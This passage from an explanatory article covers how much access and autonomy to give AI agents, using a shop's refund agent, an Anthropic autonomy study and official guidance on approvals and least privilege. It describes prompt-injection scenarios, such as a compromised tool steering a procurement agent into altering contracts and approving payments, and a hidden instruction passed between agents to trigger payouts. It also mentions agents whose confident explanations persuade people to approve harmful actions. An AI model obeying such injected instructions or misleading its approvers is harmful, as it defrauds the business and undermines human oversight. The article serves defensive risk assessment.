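The limit of five errors is a compromise. If the true error rate is 1%, chance alone will produce five or more in about one week in 20, and the shop will withdraw access unnecessarily. If the rate has risen to 3%, the weekly check will catch it about seven times in ten. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake but take more staff time.

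The Australian guidance similarly recommends evaluating agents continuously to decide when to expand or reduce their access, with rules that automatically restrict permissions after unexpected behavior. Microsoft advises teams to require new approval whenever a workflow changes materially. It also advises them to practice disabling an agent's identity and replacing its credentials so that they know how to withdraw access when needed.

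### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent issues 3,000 refunds and none of them goes to a stranger. If the chance of such a refund is p in each case, and the cases are independent, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For n cases without harm, the limit is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies only when nothing has gone wrong. For common errors, the shop can estimate the rate from the number it finds. For example, 30 wrong refunds in 3,000 would put the rate between about 0.7% and 1.4%.

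Whether a limit of 0.1% is good enough depends on the possible loss. For a harm that costs $50, it means an expected loss of at most 5 cents a case. For one that costs $500,000, it means at most $500 a case, which is no reassurance at all. To show that a harm of size L costs no more than x per case on average, the shop needs

n = 3L / x

cases without harm. If it accepts 50 cents a case, it needs 300 cases for the $50 loss and 3 million for the $500,000 loss. At 12,000 cases a year, the second number would take 250 years. A trial can therefore support more access where the worst result is small. For the large loss, the shop has to rely on a credential that can't cause it.

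Even the 0.1% depends on conditions that often fail:

- An attacker doesn't arrive at random. A period without attacks says almost nothing about the agent's resistance to them, and once an attack works, the attacker can repeat it. Someone may also wait until the shop has raised the limit.
- A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so the count starts again at zero. The same applies to new tools or rewritten instructions.
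- Three thousand refunds of duplicate charges don't show how the agent judges claims about lost parcels.
- If the refunds came in 100 batches that would each have succeeded or failed as a whole, the shop has 100 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the limit is 3%.
- The shop can count only the harm it notices. If it notices half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

Deliberate attacks by hired testers would give the shop some evidence about the first of these problems, but only for the methods they try.

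### How users extend access in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much freedom people give the company's models in millions of interactions. It combines whole sessions of Claude Code with individual tool calls that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's API.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor Claude and intervene when something needs correcting, instead of approving each step.

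There are other possible explanations. Users with 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may have needed a while to find the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction.

The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, rather than to prevent danger. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can redirect a long piece of work, but it may come too late to stop a single harmful call, as it would have at PocketOS.

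Full automatic approval also removes the permission prompt for every command at once, rather than for one class of action at a time. A user who has watched Claude edit files correctly 500 times has learned little about how it handles a live database.

For the API, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls:

| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
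| A human involved in some way | 73% |
| Human involved, simplest tasks | 87% |
| Human involved, most complex tasks | 67% |
| Irreversible action, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, those showing no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. However, a customer's own software may have included human review that Claude couldn't detect. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and agents that make many calls per task count for more in the sample.

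The 0.8% still comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. The percentage is a poor guide for the shop, because almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where most steps are easy to reverse. A support agent mainly sends replies and issues refunds, so a much larger share of its actions would be irreversible.

Human involvement was lowest on the most complex tasks, probably because people can't approve hundreds of steps one by one. On those tasks, Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. The questions are useful, but an owner shouldn't rely on them to limit the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not realize it needs to ask.

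Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the refund example supports its argument when the possible loss is small or reviewers catch few errors.

### What official guidance recommends

The Australian guidance, which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on May 1, is stricter than the refund calculation. It says organizations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends considering simpler solutions first, including dropping a low-value process, and putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

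One of its examples closely resembles the shop with an administrator's key. To reduce friction, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

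A literal reading of the guidance might rule out the shop's agent even as an adviser, since customers' orders and payments are sensitive data. The guidance doesn't define low risk. An owner could define it by the largest loss the agent could cause with its credential. A $50 refund would then be low-risk and an administrator's key would be unacceptable, however well the agent has performed.

The guidance calls for approval only where an error would be costly, such as deleting critical records, and says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions these are. Singapore's government framework for AI agents similarly lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and boundaries that users set themselves as cases for approval. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems, requires that people be able to intervene, stop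 the system and override its output. Anthropic's objection to approving every action is therefore consistent with all three.

OWASP's list of ten risks for agents is less help in choosing a level of access, because it doesn't weigh the risks against benefits. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) covers risks such as misused tools, abused privileges and agents whose confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions. That last risk is a reason to assume a low value for c. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list also introduces "least agency", under which an agent gets the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires.

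*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in 2026 in OWASP's separate list for language models. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert judgment and incident data agree most clearly on this risk. He advises companies to set limits, before an agent acts, on what it could reach if fooled. Zenity supports the list and sells security for agents, but the refund example leads to the same advice.

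NIST, the American standards institute, has a catalog of security controls and plans to adapt it for agents. On October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The only overlay available for review was an outline for predictive AI, so companies that want to apply NIST's controls to agents have to adapt the general ones themselves.

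### When one agent can influence another

A cap on one agent's credential limits the loss only if that agent can't get another agent to do more. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a test for this. The owner records what each agent can write, which other agents read it and which agents can communicate directly. If one agent could influence another strongly enough, the owner counts the second agent's permissions, and those of any agents further down the chain, as part of the first agent's reach.

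To measure the influence, Parisel places the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments below it. The distance between two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0 and a department as 1. F is between 1 and 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the data. Two resources in different departments therefore score between 0.5 and 1, and two in the same department score at most 0.25. The company chooses the threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 would select every connection between departments.

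Suppose the refund agent can write order notes, which belong to the support department. A bookkeeping agent reads those notes and the bank balance, which belongs to finance, and it can send payouts. The connection scores at least 0.5, so payouts count as part of the refund agent's reach. If the refund agent copies a hidden instruction into a note, the shop might lose far more than $50. The shop could stop the bookkeeping agent from reading the notes or require a person to approve payouts.

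Parisel describes the test as a conservative screen of how a company has set up its agents, and a connection it flags may never cause harm. The test can also miss a dangerous connection. If the shop kept orders and bank accounts in the same department, the same route to the payouts would score at most 0.25, and the test would not flag it at a threshold of 0.5.
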